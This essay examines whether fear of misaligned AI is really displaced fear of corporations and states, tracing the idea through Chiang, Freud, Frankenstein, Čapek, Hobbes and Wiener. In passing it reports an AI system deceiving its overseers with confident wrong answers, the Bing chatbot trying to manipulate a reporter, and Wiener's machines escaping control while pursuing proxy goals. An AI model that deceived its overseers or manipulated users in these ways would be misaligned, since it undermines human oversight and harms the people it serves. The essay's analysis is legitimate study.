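# Is concern about misaligned AI displaced concern about human institutions?

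## Five claims inside one argument

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that a capable enough misaligned system could permanently escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, traces this worry back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Many critics reply that people who fear such systems are really afraid of corporations, states and armies, and have moved that old fear onto AI.

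The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a much-quoted version of this reply in March 2021, in Ezra Klein's New York Times interview *The Author Behind 'Arrival' Doesn't Fear AI*. Klein told him that many technologists and philosophers worry that a superintelligent, self-replicating AI would kill everyone, and asked whether that worry came from the technology or from something deeper in how humanity thinks about itself. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same holds for most fears of technology. He then imagined a whole world run on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, free college and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology, because most of the present worry is about companies laying off workers to cut costs. He added that not all technology would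 be benign in such a world, but that people could then weigh its merits and drawbacks as technology.

Chiang answered Klein's question about extinction by talking about layoffs. A Danish safety net changes what happens to a worker replaced by a machine, but it is much less clear how it would affect a machine with goals its makers did not intend. It might do nothing, or it might help a good deal if a gentler economy gave developers less reason to hurry.

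Earlier in the conversation, Chiang had also given a separate reason to doubt the extinction scenario, a forecast about the technology that does not depend on any claim about capitalism. He expected software to advance slowly from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee, so that people would mistreat machines long before machines could threaten people. This progression fits later developments rather poorly. By 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

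Readers have taken the remark in several ways. The newspaper later re-released the interview under the heading *Best Of: Why Sci-Fi Legend Ted Chiang Fears Capitalism, Not A.I.*, as if fearing one meant not fearing the other. Klein returned to the remark in a column, *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (2023), which the website Portside reprinted as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* He added that there is also plenty to fear when the state controls the technology, and complained that people discuss what AI can do but neglect the business models behind it. He ended by amending Chiang's remark, suggesting that most fears about capitalism are fears about our inability to regulate it. Klein does not deny that a machine could go wrong by itself, but he thinks the question "Who will these machines serve?" is more banal and perhaps more pressing.

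### Misalignment, misuse and accident

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour as a list of instructions. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a check, such as a correct answer in mathematics, and penalises the rest. Developers choose these examples and rewards, but they have to test the model to learn how it behaves, and the *International AI Safety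 Report 2026* notes that even they often cannot meaningfully explain what it does.

An AI system could do harm that nobody asked for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI harms partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. If a hacker gets an AI system to help attack a power station, the hacker means harm, and this is misuse. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, nobody means harm, and the paper calls this a mistake, though "accident" is the more common word. In the paper's example of misalignment, a system gives its overseers confident answers that survive scrutiny, although it has information that the answers are wrong. The paper defines misalignment as harm that the system causes "knowingly" against the developer's intent, but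 it stretches that word to cover even a bias that training has left in the model.

Their definition of misuse is too narrow for this subject because it covers only cases where the user acts against the developer's wishes. It would exclude a government that builds an AI system to hunt dissidents and gets the system it wanted, which is the sort of case many critics of institutions have in mind. In the wider sense, misuse means a person directing an AI system to do harm, whether that person is a lone hacker, a minister or the head of the company that made it.

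The developer and the user of an AI system can also intend different things. Klein's column dwells on a February 2023 exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote to the reporter Kevin Roose about stealing nuclear codes and tried to persuade him that his marriage was dull. Microsoft had not wanted this, but Roose had more or less requested it by asking the chatbot about its "shadow self". Klein observes that one can describe the chatbot as a machine that went rogue or as one that understood its user perfectly. A case of misalignment is clear only when both the developer and the user would object.

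Progress against misalignment does not automatically reduce misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AI agents of general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. The reason is that a system which faithfully does what people want is more useful to those who want to do something terrible.

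Some fears about institutions fit neither word. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* argues that AI could corrode liberal democracy even if it works exactly as intended and nobody misuses it, because it would strengthen the existing concentration of capital. Shah and colleagues would probably call this a structural risk, their term for harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

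### Displacement and projection

The critics' reply borrows, often without naming it, Sigmund Freud's idea of displacement, in which a fear moves from its real object to a substitute that is easier to face. Freud's standard example was Little Hans, a five-year-old who would not go out into the street because he was afraid that a horse would bite him. In *Inhibitions, Symptoms and Anxiety* (1926), Freud describes the boy as jealous of his father, wishing him out of the way and dreading his revenge. He compares Hans with a young servant who loves the mistress of the house and fears her husband. Freud says the servant's fear is natural, not a phobia, and that Hans's fear would have been just as natural if he had shown it towards his father. It was a neurosis only because a horse had replaced the father.

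Projection is attributing one's own traits or motives to someone or something else. Freud (1911), in *Psycho-Analytic Notes on an Autobiographical Account of a Case of Paranoia*, developed the idea from the memoirs of Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge with delusions of persecution. In Freud's account, a person suppresses a feeling, and its content returns in distorted form as a perception of the outside world. "I hate him" becomes "He hates me", which then justifies the hatred. Freud thought projection was a regular part of everyone's attitude to the external world, not only of illness.

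In displacement, people move a real fear from one object to another, while in projection they attribute a motive of their own to someone else. Workers who cannot do much about their employer, or citizens who cannot do much about their government, displace their fear when they come to dread a robot instead. A guilty executive who has spent a career crushing competitors projects when he assumes that a machine will also want to crush whatever stands in its way. A critic who claims displacement should be able to point to people whom an institution threatens, and a critic who claims projection should be able to point to people who have the ruthless motive themselves. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, and critics do not always make clear which they mean.

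Neither story shows what the feared thing can do. Freud's original case history (1909), which the Posen Library excerpts as *Little Hans*, records that the boy traced his fear to a summer in Gmunden, where another father had warned his child that a horse would bite if offered a finger. Freud thought the connection was loose and the horse's role rather accidental. The behaviourists Joseph Wolpe and Stanley Rachman later rejected his reading and held that a simple fright involving horses was enough to explain the phobia. But even if Freud was right that the horse stood for the boy's father, the warning was sensible, because horses do bite.

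### The five claims

The argument that fear of misaligned AI is "really" fear of institutions contains at least five claims.

- The origin claim: fear of misaligned AI grew out of experience with human institutions.
- The resemblance claim: corporations, markets and bureaucracies already are what people fear AI will become.
- The debunking claim: because the fear has that origin, it gives no reason to believe in the danger.
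- The root-cause claim: misalignment is real, but the institutions that build AI are its underlying cause.
- The diversion claim: talk of rogue AI draws attention and blame away from institutions, to their benefit.

Chiang's sentence best fits the origin claim, although "best understood as" is vague enough to fit others. The newspaper's later heading makes it read more like the debunking claim. Klein's complaint about neglected business models is close to the diversion claim, and his last line, about the failure to regulate, could be the start of a root-cause claim.

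It matters which of these claims a critic means, because a person can accept one and reject the next. Even if historians proved the origin claim by tracing every story of rebellious machines to somebody's experience of a factory, a barracks or a ministry, the debunking claim could still be false, since experience of an institution may teach something that also applies to AI. A clerk who has watched an office hit all its targets while failing to serve its purpose has seen one way that pursuing a goal goes wrong, and may be quick to recognise it elsewhere. But the debunking claim has the origin claim as its premise, so anyone who refutes the origin claim also refutes the debunking claim.

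Resemblance does not require a common origin either. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, but neither inherited its shape from the other. An engineer might work out how a machine could pursue the wrong goal without ever thinking about corporations, and still describe a machine that closely resembles one. Resemblance alone also doesn't debunk anything. Chiang's 2017 essay likened superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the blogger Scott Alexander called the likeness "a good point" but rejected the essay.

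The root-cause claim and the debunking claim conflict. A critic who says that reckless companies will build misaligned machines has granted that misaligned machines are a danger, and so cannot also dismiss that danger as a disguised fear of companies. A critic can hold both claims only by arguing that the fear itself is no evidence of danger but that something else shows the danger is real. In that case, the debunking no longer gives anyone a reason to worry less.

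A true alarm can divert attention as well as a false one. A mill owner who talks only about the rising river during the week of a boiler inspection may well be trying to distract the inspectors, even if the river is rising. Conversely, if a groundless fear of rogue AI led a parliament to supervise AI companies strictly, the debunking claim would be true and the diversion claim false.

The five claims need different kinds of evidence, some from history, some from experiments on AI systems, and some from the study of politics and the press.

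| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Early writers on dangerous machines modelled them on states, armies or employers; the fear rises and falls with people's experience of institutions | People reach the fear by technical reasoning alone, or hold it equally under very different institutions |
| Resemblance | Institutions pursue goals that none of their members endorse, and resist correction as a misaligned AI system would | Institutions differ from AI systems in ways that bear on the danger, for example because they act through people who can refuse |
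| Debunking | People would hold the fear just as firmly if there were no danger, and their experience of institutions teaches nothing about AI | The experience behind the fear bears on how AI systems behave, so that the fear tracks a real danger |
| Root-cause | Misaligned behaviour follows from haste, rivalry or the pursuit of profit, and becomes rare when developers work under other incentives | Misaligned behaviour persists when careful developers, in no hurry and with good intentions, train the system |
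| Diversion | Coverage, money or legislation moves from harm by institutions to rogue AI, and the institutions gain | Attention to both rises together, or talk of rogue AI leads to rules that restrain the institutions |

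## Political fear in Gothic monsters and the sublime, 1757 to 1921

The best historical evidence for the origin claim comes from British writing about the French Revolution. In the 1790s, politicians and pamphleteers described the new French state as a monster that would devour the people who had made it. Within a generation, Mary Shelley used their images in *Frankenstein*, which has shaped talk of artificial creatures ever since. So critics have some grounds for finding a political fear behind the dread of machines. But writers differ on what the monster is and who made it, and often they don't seem to be describing fear of an institution.

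### The sublime and the revolutionary state

Some of the vocabulary came from aesthetics. In *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of Our Ideas of the Sublime and Beautiful* (1757), Edmund Burke tried to explain why terrible things can delight us. He called this mixture of terror and awe the sublime, and thought anything that suggests pain or danger could cause it, provided the danger is not too close. Vast and obscure things cause it readily, obscure ones because fear shrinks once people can see the full extent of a danger. Power also causes it, but only when it does not serve us. Burke contrasted the ox, whose useful strength nobody finds grand, with the bull, whose dangerous strength often appears in sublime descriptions. Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) revised this account by placing the sublime in the observer rather than the object, which means the feeling does not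 measure the danger. A mountain too large to take in or a storm that could kill humbles the senses, but it also makes someone watching from safety aware of a power of reason that neither can match.

Burke's examples already included institutions. He noted that despotic governments keep their rulers out of public sight because obscurity increases fear, and he thought the power of kings and commanders inspires terror much as a wild animal's does. But his examples also include the ocean, the night, serpents and God, and the *Enquiry* gives no reason to think that the fear of government came first and the other fears grew out of it.

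Forty years later Burke was the best-known British opponent of the Revolution, and he used this vocabulary to describe France. In his *Letters on a Regicide Peace* (1796), he called the revolutionary state "a vast, tremendous, unformed spectre" that had risen from the tomb of the murdered monarchy. It is huge, terrifying and indistinct, all qualities that the *Enquiry* had linked to the sublime. It goes "straight forward to its end, unappalled by peril, unchecked by remorse", and despises all common maxims and all common means. Those words could appear unchanged in a present-day warning about superintelligent machines. This is about as good as evidence for the origin claim gets, since at least one writer arrived at the picture of a tireless, unscrupulous pursuer of goals by looking at a state.

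The better-known image of a monster that eats its makers comes from Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) and expresses a rather different fear. Burke was quoting, with approval, a speech by La Tour du Pin, the French minister of war, about "a species of political monster" that always devours its producers. The minister had told the National Assembly that whole regiments were breaking their oaths. He said that an army should only ever act as an instrument, and that the monster is the military democracy that results once an army begins to deliberate and act on its own resolutions. He was speaking for the institution and feared that soldiers would stop obeying, whereas citizens who fear an army mostly fear that soldiers will obey an order to shoot. His worry about an instrument that makes its own decisions is closer than theirs to the worry about misaligned AI.

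Burke was also afraid of the people who design new societies. In *A Letter to a Noble Lord* (1796), he wrote that the heart of a thoroughbred metaphysician comes nearer to "the cold malignity of a wicked spirit" than to human frailty and passion. Such philosophers, he wrote, care no more for the people in their experiments than for mice in an air pump. British conservatives had a local example in William Godwin, who in *Political Justice* (1793) looked forward to a race of adults, perhaps immortal, who would no longer have children or need government. The *Anti-Jacobin Review*, a magazine founded to fight such ideas, called the disciples of Godwin and his wife, the feminist writer Mary Wollstonecraft, the spawn of a monster.

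### How Mary Shelley made the monster private

Their daughter published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818 and dedicated it to Godwin. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, builds a living creature from parts of corpses and runs away from it in disgust. Everyone the creature approaches drives it off, and it takes revenge by killing Victor's young brother, best friend and bride.

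The literary scholar Lee Sterrenburg traced much of this to the conservative writing of the 1790s, and Baldick (1987), in *The Monster Speaks*, accepts the derivation. Grave-robbing, for instance, was already a stock crime of fictional radicals. In George Walker's novel *The Vagabond* (1798), a young follower of Godwin digs up bodies for an anatomist who wants to prove that humans have no souls. The young man's teacher lectures a crowd on Godwin's principles until it riots. The teacher then cries out that a "many-headed monster" will devour them all. Ingolstadt, the Bavarian university town where Victor makes his creature, also had political associations. The French priest Augustin Barruel had blamed the whole Revolution on the Illuminati, a secret society from the town, which in his account gave birth to "that disastrous monster called Jacobin", after the radical faction that ruled France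 during the Terror. Mary Shelley studied Barruel on her travels in 1814.

These are good grounds for claiming influence, because they rest partly on what Shelley is known to have read. But Sterrenburg's main point is that she turned a quarrel between parties into a quarrel between one man and the being he made, told by narrators who contradict each other. Walker's grave-robber works for a movement, and says that his task fitted him "for the event of any revolution". Victor works alone in a room at the top of a house, and his motive is personal, since he imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator. The novel is set in the 1790s but leaves out the Revolution.

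The creature has read history and argues like an Enlightenment philosopher. "I was benevolent and good," he tells Victor; "misery made me a fiend." Wollstonecraft had used the same defence in her history of the French Revolution (1794). She agreed with Burke that the Paris rebels were monsters, but argued that centuries of despotism had bred them and that such offspring would always devour their parents. Shelley could therefore draw on two opposite diagnoses. Burke blamed the reformers for making something unnatural, while Wollstonecraft blamed the old regime for abusing the people in its charge. Baldick thinks the novel holds both positions in an unstable balance. Even in Wollstonecraft's account, which blames an institution, the monster represents the people the institution abused rather than the institution itself.

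The creature of 1818 probably has nothing to do with machines either. Baldick dismisses the technological reading as premature. Victor does not want a robot, servant or labour-saving device, and the creature has no mechanical characteristics and wants company. Early readers who liked the book tended to take the creature's side. A reviewer in *Knight's Quarterly Magazine* wrote in 1824 that justice was indisputably with him, and Percy Shelley, the author's husband, wrote that the moral was that a person who is treated ill will become wicked.

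Frankenstein's creature does owe a good deal of his terror to the sublime. Victor meets him on a glacier among enormous mountains, and Shelley's 1831 revision made the scene grander, with a wall of ice overhead and the thunder of avalanches. The playbill of the first stage version, in 1823, left a blank for the creature's name, which she thought a rather good way of naming the unnameable. Size, power and obscurity are all sources of the sublime in Burke's account. But the novel also shows how much of the terror depends on obscurity. De Lacey, a blind old man who can judge the creature only by his words, is the one person who gives him a kind hearing. Others scream or reach for a weapon when they see him, before he can explain what he wants.

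### Slaves, crowds, trade unions and the Irish

The creature speaks in Shelley's novel, but in Richard Brinsley Peake's play *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein* (1823) he has the mind of an infant and never learns to speak. The theatre's management, under attack from moral campaigners, advertised the play as a lesson about prying too far into nature. Baldick shows that most later stage versions followed Peake, as did the 1931 film. Shelley brought some of this piety into her revised edition, where Victor calls the creature a monument of "presumption" for the first time, and advice to submit to the will of Heaven replaces a speech against harsh punishment.

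Politicians found a silent, violent giant much easier to use. In 1824 George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons that freeing a West Indian slave with a man's strength but an infant's reason would raise up a creature like the one in "a recent romance". An 1833 cartoon showed the sovereignty of the masses as a devilish figure overwhelming the privileged classes who had reluctantly brought him to life. In her novel *Mary Barton* (1848), Elizabeth Gaskell told the story of John Barton, a trade unionist who becomes dangerous, and compared the actions of the uneducated to those of the monster. She was more sympathetic than most, and asked why "we" had made such people what they are. In 1866 the magazine *Punch* printed "The Brummagem Frankenstein", in which the reformer John Bright tiptoes past a giant representing Birmingham's working-class demonstrators. It printed "The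 Irish Frankenstein" in 1882, after assassins had killed two senior officials in Dublin. Marilyn Butler, who reviewed Baldick's book for the London Review of Books in 1988, observed that nearly all his English examples from the early and middle part of the century show the populace stirring into life.

These cases need little interpretation, because the speeches and captions name their targets. They show beyond reasonable doubt that people used an artificial creature to express political fears. They also show powerful people using it to express their fear of people without power. This fits displacement badly, because no institution was threatening Canning, who was a minister in the government that kept the slaves enslaved.

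Someone who favours the origin claim could reply that slavery, the factory and the empire are institutions too, and that the masters' fear came from running them. That is true, and may even be the better version of the claim. Canning spoke a few months after thousands of enslaved people rose up in the British colony of Demerara. But in this version, the dread of rebellious machines comes from employers and slaveholders who expected their workers to turn on them. The worker Ted Chiang has in mind, who is about to lose a job to a machine, fears the employer instead. The two versions therefore imply quite different accusations against someone who worries about AI today.

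### Marx's monsters and Moretti's

Karl Marx comes closer to what the critics need, because he portrayed an economic system as a monster that even its owners cannot control. *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, opens with the spectre of communism, and Marilyn Butler quotes a remark that this spectre first appeared in Burke's writing. The *Manifesto* also compares modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up by his spells. In *Capital* (1867), Marx described capital as dead labour that lives, like a vampire, by sucking living labour, and the machinery of a large factory as a mechanical monster whose body fills whole buildings. Yet Marx displaced nothing, since he named capital in the same sentence that compared it to a vampire.

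The literary historian Franco Moretti applied the idea of displacement to the fiction itself in a 1982 essay. He argued that Frankenstein's monster represents the worker and Count Dracula represents capital, the two halves of one frightened society. Like the industrial working class, the monster is artificial and collective. He is made from the limbs of the poor, has no name of his own, and belongs to his maker in the sense that someone might be called "a Ford worker". Victor cannot help making him and then cannot bear that he exists, much as capitalists need workers and fear them. Dracula hardly enjoys his wealth. He invests his gold to conquer the City of London, and he can never have enough.

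In Moretti's view, such stories move a conflict from inside society to outside it. A reader who might have seen masters against workers instead sees the human species against a race of devils. Anyone who fights the monster then represents all of humanity, however mediocre he is, and the reader accepts him without objection. This is probably the essay's most useful point for critics of AI fears, because it gives them a specific suspicion to check. When people say that machines threaten "humanity", it is fair to ask whether the word obscures a conflict between some humans and others. The word alone doesn't show that it does, since a threat can be to everyone, as smallpox was.

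Moretti's reading of the monster has some support in the text. The creature hears his neighbours discuss property and rank, and concludes that a man with neither wealth nor high birth is "doomed to waste his powers for the profit of the chosen few". Baldick calls the analogy with the working class perceptive but slightly premature, because it relies on what later writers did with the story, and he complains that Moretti accepted second-hand accounts of the novel as a conservative fable. Another critic, Paul O'Flinn, finds the novel's wage-earners among the sailors in the Arctic. They threaten to mutiny unless their captain turns back, and he saves his own life by giving in.

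Moretti also pointed out that these monsters return in times of crisis: in the industrial revolution, in the 1890s, in Germany after the First World War, and in Hollywood after the crash of 1929. This pattern would support the origin claim, but a fair test would also have to include the quiet years. Monsters appeared on the London stage in the 1820s and in cartoons in 1833, 1843, 1866 and 1882, and filmmakers revived them in 1956. There are so many appearances to choose from, and so few decades without a crisis, that almost any theory of their timing would seem to fit.

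### A monster that can stand for anything

Interpretations of Frankenstein's monster have the same problem. Baldick quotes the critic Paul Sherwin's list of what scholars have taken the monster to be, which includes the unconscious, the Jungian shadow, Rousseau's natural man, the misunderstood impulse to revolution, the author's abandoned baby, an aberrant signifier, analytical reasoning and alienating labour. Baldick argues that Shelley overloaded the book with parallel political, sexual, psychological and Miltonic codes, so no single interpretation can convincingly rule out all the others.

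The creature can be read as a proletariat, a baby or a faculty of the mind, so he can also be read as a corporation. That reading is poor evidence that corporations were what frightened people, because an observation supports a theory only if it would have been less likely had the theory been false. Burke's letters and Canning's speech therefore deserve more weight than Moretti's ingenious essay, since Burke and Canning named what they feared.

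The same image may also have served so many purposes because the situations it describes are alike. In each, somebody has created or strengthened something that can act, has come to depend on it, and can no longer make it obey. This can happen with armies, crowds, servants, children and perhaps machines. A writer who knows one such case will see that the image fits another, even if no one case is the source of the others.

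### Butler's machines

The English writer Samuel Butler is a good test case because he wrote about actual machines and explained his reasoning. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he describes machinery as a new kingdom of life that is evolving much faster than plants and animals. He compares a simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, to show how far machines have come. He argues that usefulness to humans plays the role of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. People are also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He concludes that humans will eventually become the inferior race.

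In Butler's argument, neither people nor machines mean any harm. He expects the machines to treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, because they will need us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He still ends by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this has become impossible, our servitude has already begun.

The letter blames no government, army or company. Its clearest mention of an institution is "the insolence of office", in a list of human troubles, borrowed from *Hamlet*, that machines will be spared. Butler also says that more men every day are "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. A reader could take this as a reference to factories, but he uses it to show how much people depend on machines and doesn't complain about employers. He started from biology. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines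 and evolution, says that Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand, and that in 1862 he published a dialogue for and against the theory in the same newspaper.

The letter is plainly also a joke, so it is hard to tell how serious Butler was. He developed the letter's ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its modern machines after reading a professor's treatise against them. The treatise comes a little closer than the letter to a fear of markets. The professor argues that machines serve in order to rule. He says they reward people who hasten their development, while people who neglect them or use inferior ones suffer for it. That is a fair description of competition between manufacturers, though the professor draws no moral about them.

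Butler matters more to this history than his tone might suggest. When Alan Turing said in a talk in about 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, he referred his audience to Butler's *Erewhon*. The talk is a documented link between nineteenth-century fiction and one of the founders of the modern worry about AI, but Butler had the least to say about institutions of any writer in this section.

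### Čapek's company

Institutions are everywhere in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". It appeared in 1920 and opened in Prague early in 1921. Jerz (1999) explains that the Czech word *robota* means drudgery or servitude, and that Čapek's Robots are artificial people of flesh, grown from a chemical substitute for living matter. The 1923 English version, which made the play famous abroad, merged two of the Robots into one character and toned down the ending.

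The Robots in *R.U.R.* exist because they are cheap. Domin, the general manager, says the best worker is the one with the smallest requirements, so the inventor left out everything that makes a man more expensive. A Robot costs a hundred and fifty dollars, and factories that do not buy them will go bankrupt. When American workers smash the Robots, people arm the Robots against the workers, and governments then buy Robots as soldiers. One newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders, which is misuse rather than revolt. Meanwhile, humans have stopped having children. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers keep ordering. Dr Gall, the head of research, says that anyone who proposed stopping production altogether would be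 stoned to death.

Once the Robots have surrounded the building, the people inside argue about who is to blame. Alquist, the builder, blames the shareholders, whose dividends "are the ruin of mankind". Domin replies that he never worked an hour for dividends and that he wanted to free everyone from labour. Busman, the business manager, blames the number of Robots, which he says nobody in the company chose: "It's the demand that controls the output." If the play ended there, it would clearly illustrate the root-cause claim.

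But Gall confesses that he secretly changed the character of a few hundred Robots, chiefly by making them more irritable, and he thinks this explains the revolt. Radius, who leads the attack, is one of them. The company did not ask for the change and had a financial reason to oppose it. When Domin's future wife Helena first suggested giving the Robots souls, the engineer answered that this was not in the company's interest, and Busman that it would raise the cost of production. Gall did it because Helena asked him to, and she asked because she thought that Robots who were more like people could not hate them. Busman objects that only one Robot in a million was altered, so it cannot matter. Čapek leaves the dispute open, but the two explanations fit together well enough, since the few Robots Gall altered could lead the many that the company had sold.

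The Robots are fairly obviously workers. Their manifesto borrows the language of international revolution ("Good heavens, who taught them these phrases?" Domin asks), and they spare Alquist because he works with his hands. The play also involves some projection, or at least imitation. Asked why the Robots killed everyone, Radius answers that you must slaughter and dominate if you want to be human beings, and adds, "Read history." Rebellious slaves remained a favourite model after Čapek, as in H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, living tools that turn on the race that bred them.

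Displacement is harder to find. Freud's Little Hans feared a horse in place of his father, but in *R.U.R.* the company, its shareholders and its government customers are present or openly discussed, and the Robots are a danger in addition to them. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to his invention, and told them he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Even so, the Robots in his play remain dangerous after the audience has understood the men.

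## States and armies described as machines, from Hobbes to the Cold War

Čapek put a company and its dangerous creatures in the same play, but in an older tradition the institution itself is the artificial creature. Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has a kind of artificial life, since a heart is only a spring and joints are only wheels. He said people can therefore also build an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, to protect them, and that the state is such a man. The sovereign is its soul, the magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are the nerves that make each limb do its duty, and civil war is its death.

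Hobbes admired this machine. He wrote in exile from the English Civil War, and he feared what people do to each other when no state restrains them. Bhorat, writing on automata in Hobbes's thought, argues that the Hobbesian state is itself an automated device, meant to move people away from fear of the future. John Locke objected in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), asking why people who guard against polecats and foxes should think it safe to be devoured by lions. Locke worried that people would make something strong and then be unable to restrain it, and he expressed this worry without comparing the state to a machine.

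Kimmerly-Smith (2014), in *Frankenstein's Monster*, notes that Baldick connected Hobbes's artificial man to Frankenstein's creature, and proposes a Hobbesian reading of the whole novel. But he also writes that Hobbes's ideas had all but vanished from mainstream British debate for well over a century, and dates their first major reappearance in England to 1812. Mary Shelley's father was one of the few who did read Hobbes, so Hobbes may have influenced the novel, or both writers may have had the same thought about things people make.

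### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

In October 1948, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar interested in mathematical logic, reviewed it in *Le Monde* that December and linked the computer to Hobbes's Leviathan. *Règne machinal* (2021), by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the review as an early warning.

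Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect figures on production, markets and opinion, use average human psychology to predict what was likely to happen, and pick the most favourable decision. He drew on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann's study of how players with conflicting interests should choose. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could force everyone else, without violence, to choose between ruin and co-operating with the plan. Dubarle thought people were still too unpredictable for this, and pointed to the Gallup poll's failure to predict President Truman's election a few weeks earlier. Predictions would become stable only if skilled players exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if the masses willingly left decisions to a few. Dubarle thought the result would be a political Leviathan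 far worse than Hobbes's.

Dubarle feared a state made stronger by a machine that has no aims of its own. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, adds that French engineers were modelling the computer on an institution. Louis Couffignal, who led the French effort to build one, wanted to copy the division of labour in an office of human calculators, and called the design above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. His machine had no stored program, and the project failed in 1952. Triclot thinks Dubarle imagined Couffignal's office on the scale of the whole world. This is good evidence for the origin claim, because both the fear and the machine's design came from institutions. Dubarle's own fear soon faded, and he wrote in 1950 that there was still time to think about it.

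Wiener (1950) discussed Dubarle's review in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the revised edition of 1954, he quoted it at length and replied that the danger was people using governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. The machine itself was much too crude to take over humanity. Leaders might even gain this control without the machine, by adopting political techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought this had already begun, because government agencies in Washington were applying game theory to war and he saw signs that the Russians were doing the same. In his view, both sides of the Cold War therefore already had a kind of governing machine, made up of "a machine-like group of men".

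A few pages later, he wrote that when any organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. His examples were bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations.

Wiener had long distrusted such bodies. In 1947 he refused to send a wartime paper to a researcher at an aircraft company because the man was working on guided missiles, which Wiener thought had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. Beyond THC quotes a 1949 newspaper essay in which he warned that combining the new machines with the value that factories already put on people would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Wiener had no need to disguise a fear of institutions as a fear of machines, though he would be the likeliest person to have done so, because he attacked the institutions by name.

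### The argument of 1960

The argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rests on the fact that machines had begun to learn, and it involves no tyrant. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for such things as pieces won and freedom to move. A learning program periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and he concluded that it had escaped that person's completely effective control.

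Wiener then argued that although people may be able to understand anything a machine does, understanding takes time, and the machine may have finished by then. An operator who can switch the machine off may therefore not know in time that he should. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

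The last step concerns the machine's goal. A general who wants a machine to decide when to launch nuclear missiles cannot train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt needs to be certain that its purpose is the one people really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

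His two arguments differ at every step.

| | People use machines to control others (1954 edition) | A machine carries out the wrong purpose (1960) |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine can do | It is too crude to act independently | It learns, and can outplay its programmer |
| Who has a harmful aim | A ruler, or a group that wants power | Nobody |
| How the harm happens | Those in charge treat people as predictable parts | The stated goal omits something people care about |
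| Why people fail to prevent it | They accept the machine's decisions without asking about its principles | It acts before they understand what it is doing |
| What would help | Leaders who know what they want and take responsibility for it | A correctly stated goal, or a machine people can interrupt in time |

The factory owner only wants to sell bottles, and the general wants to defend his country. A hospital that gave a badly stated goal to a fast machine that learns would face the same problem, even though it has no enemies and perhaps no shareholders. Wiener's 1960 argument uses none of the premises of his reply to Dubarle, and it begins by abandoning the premise that machines are too crude to act for themselves.

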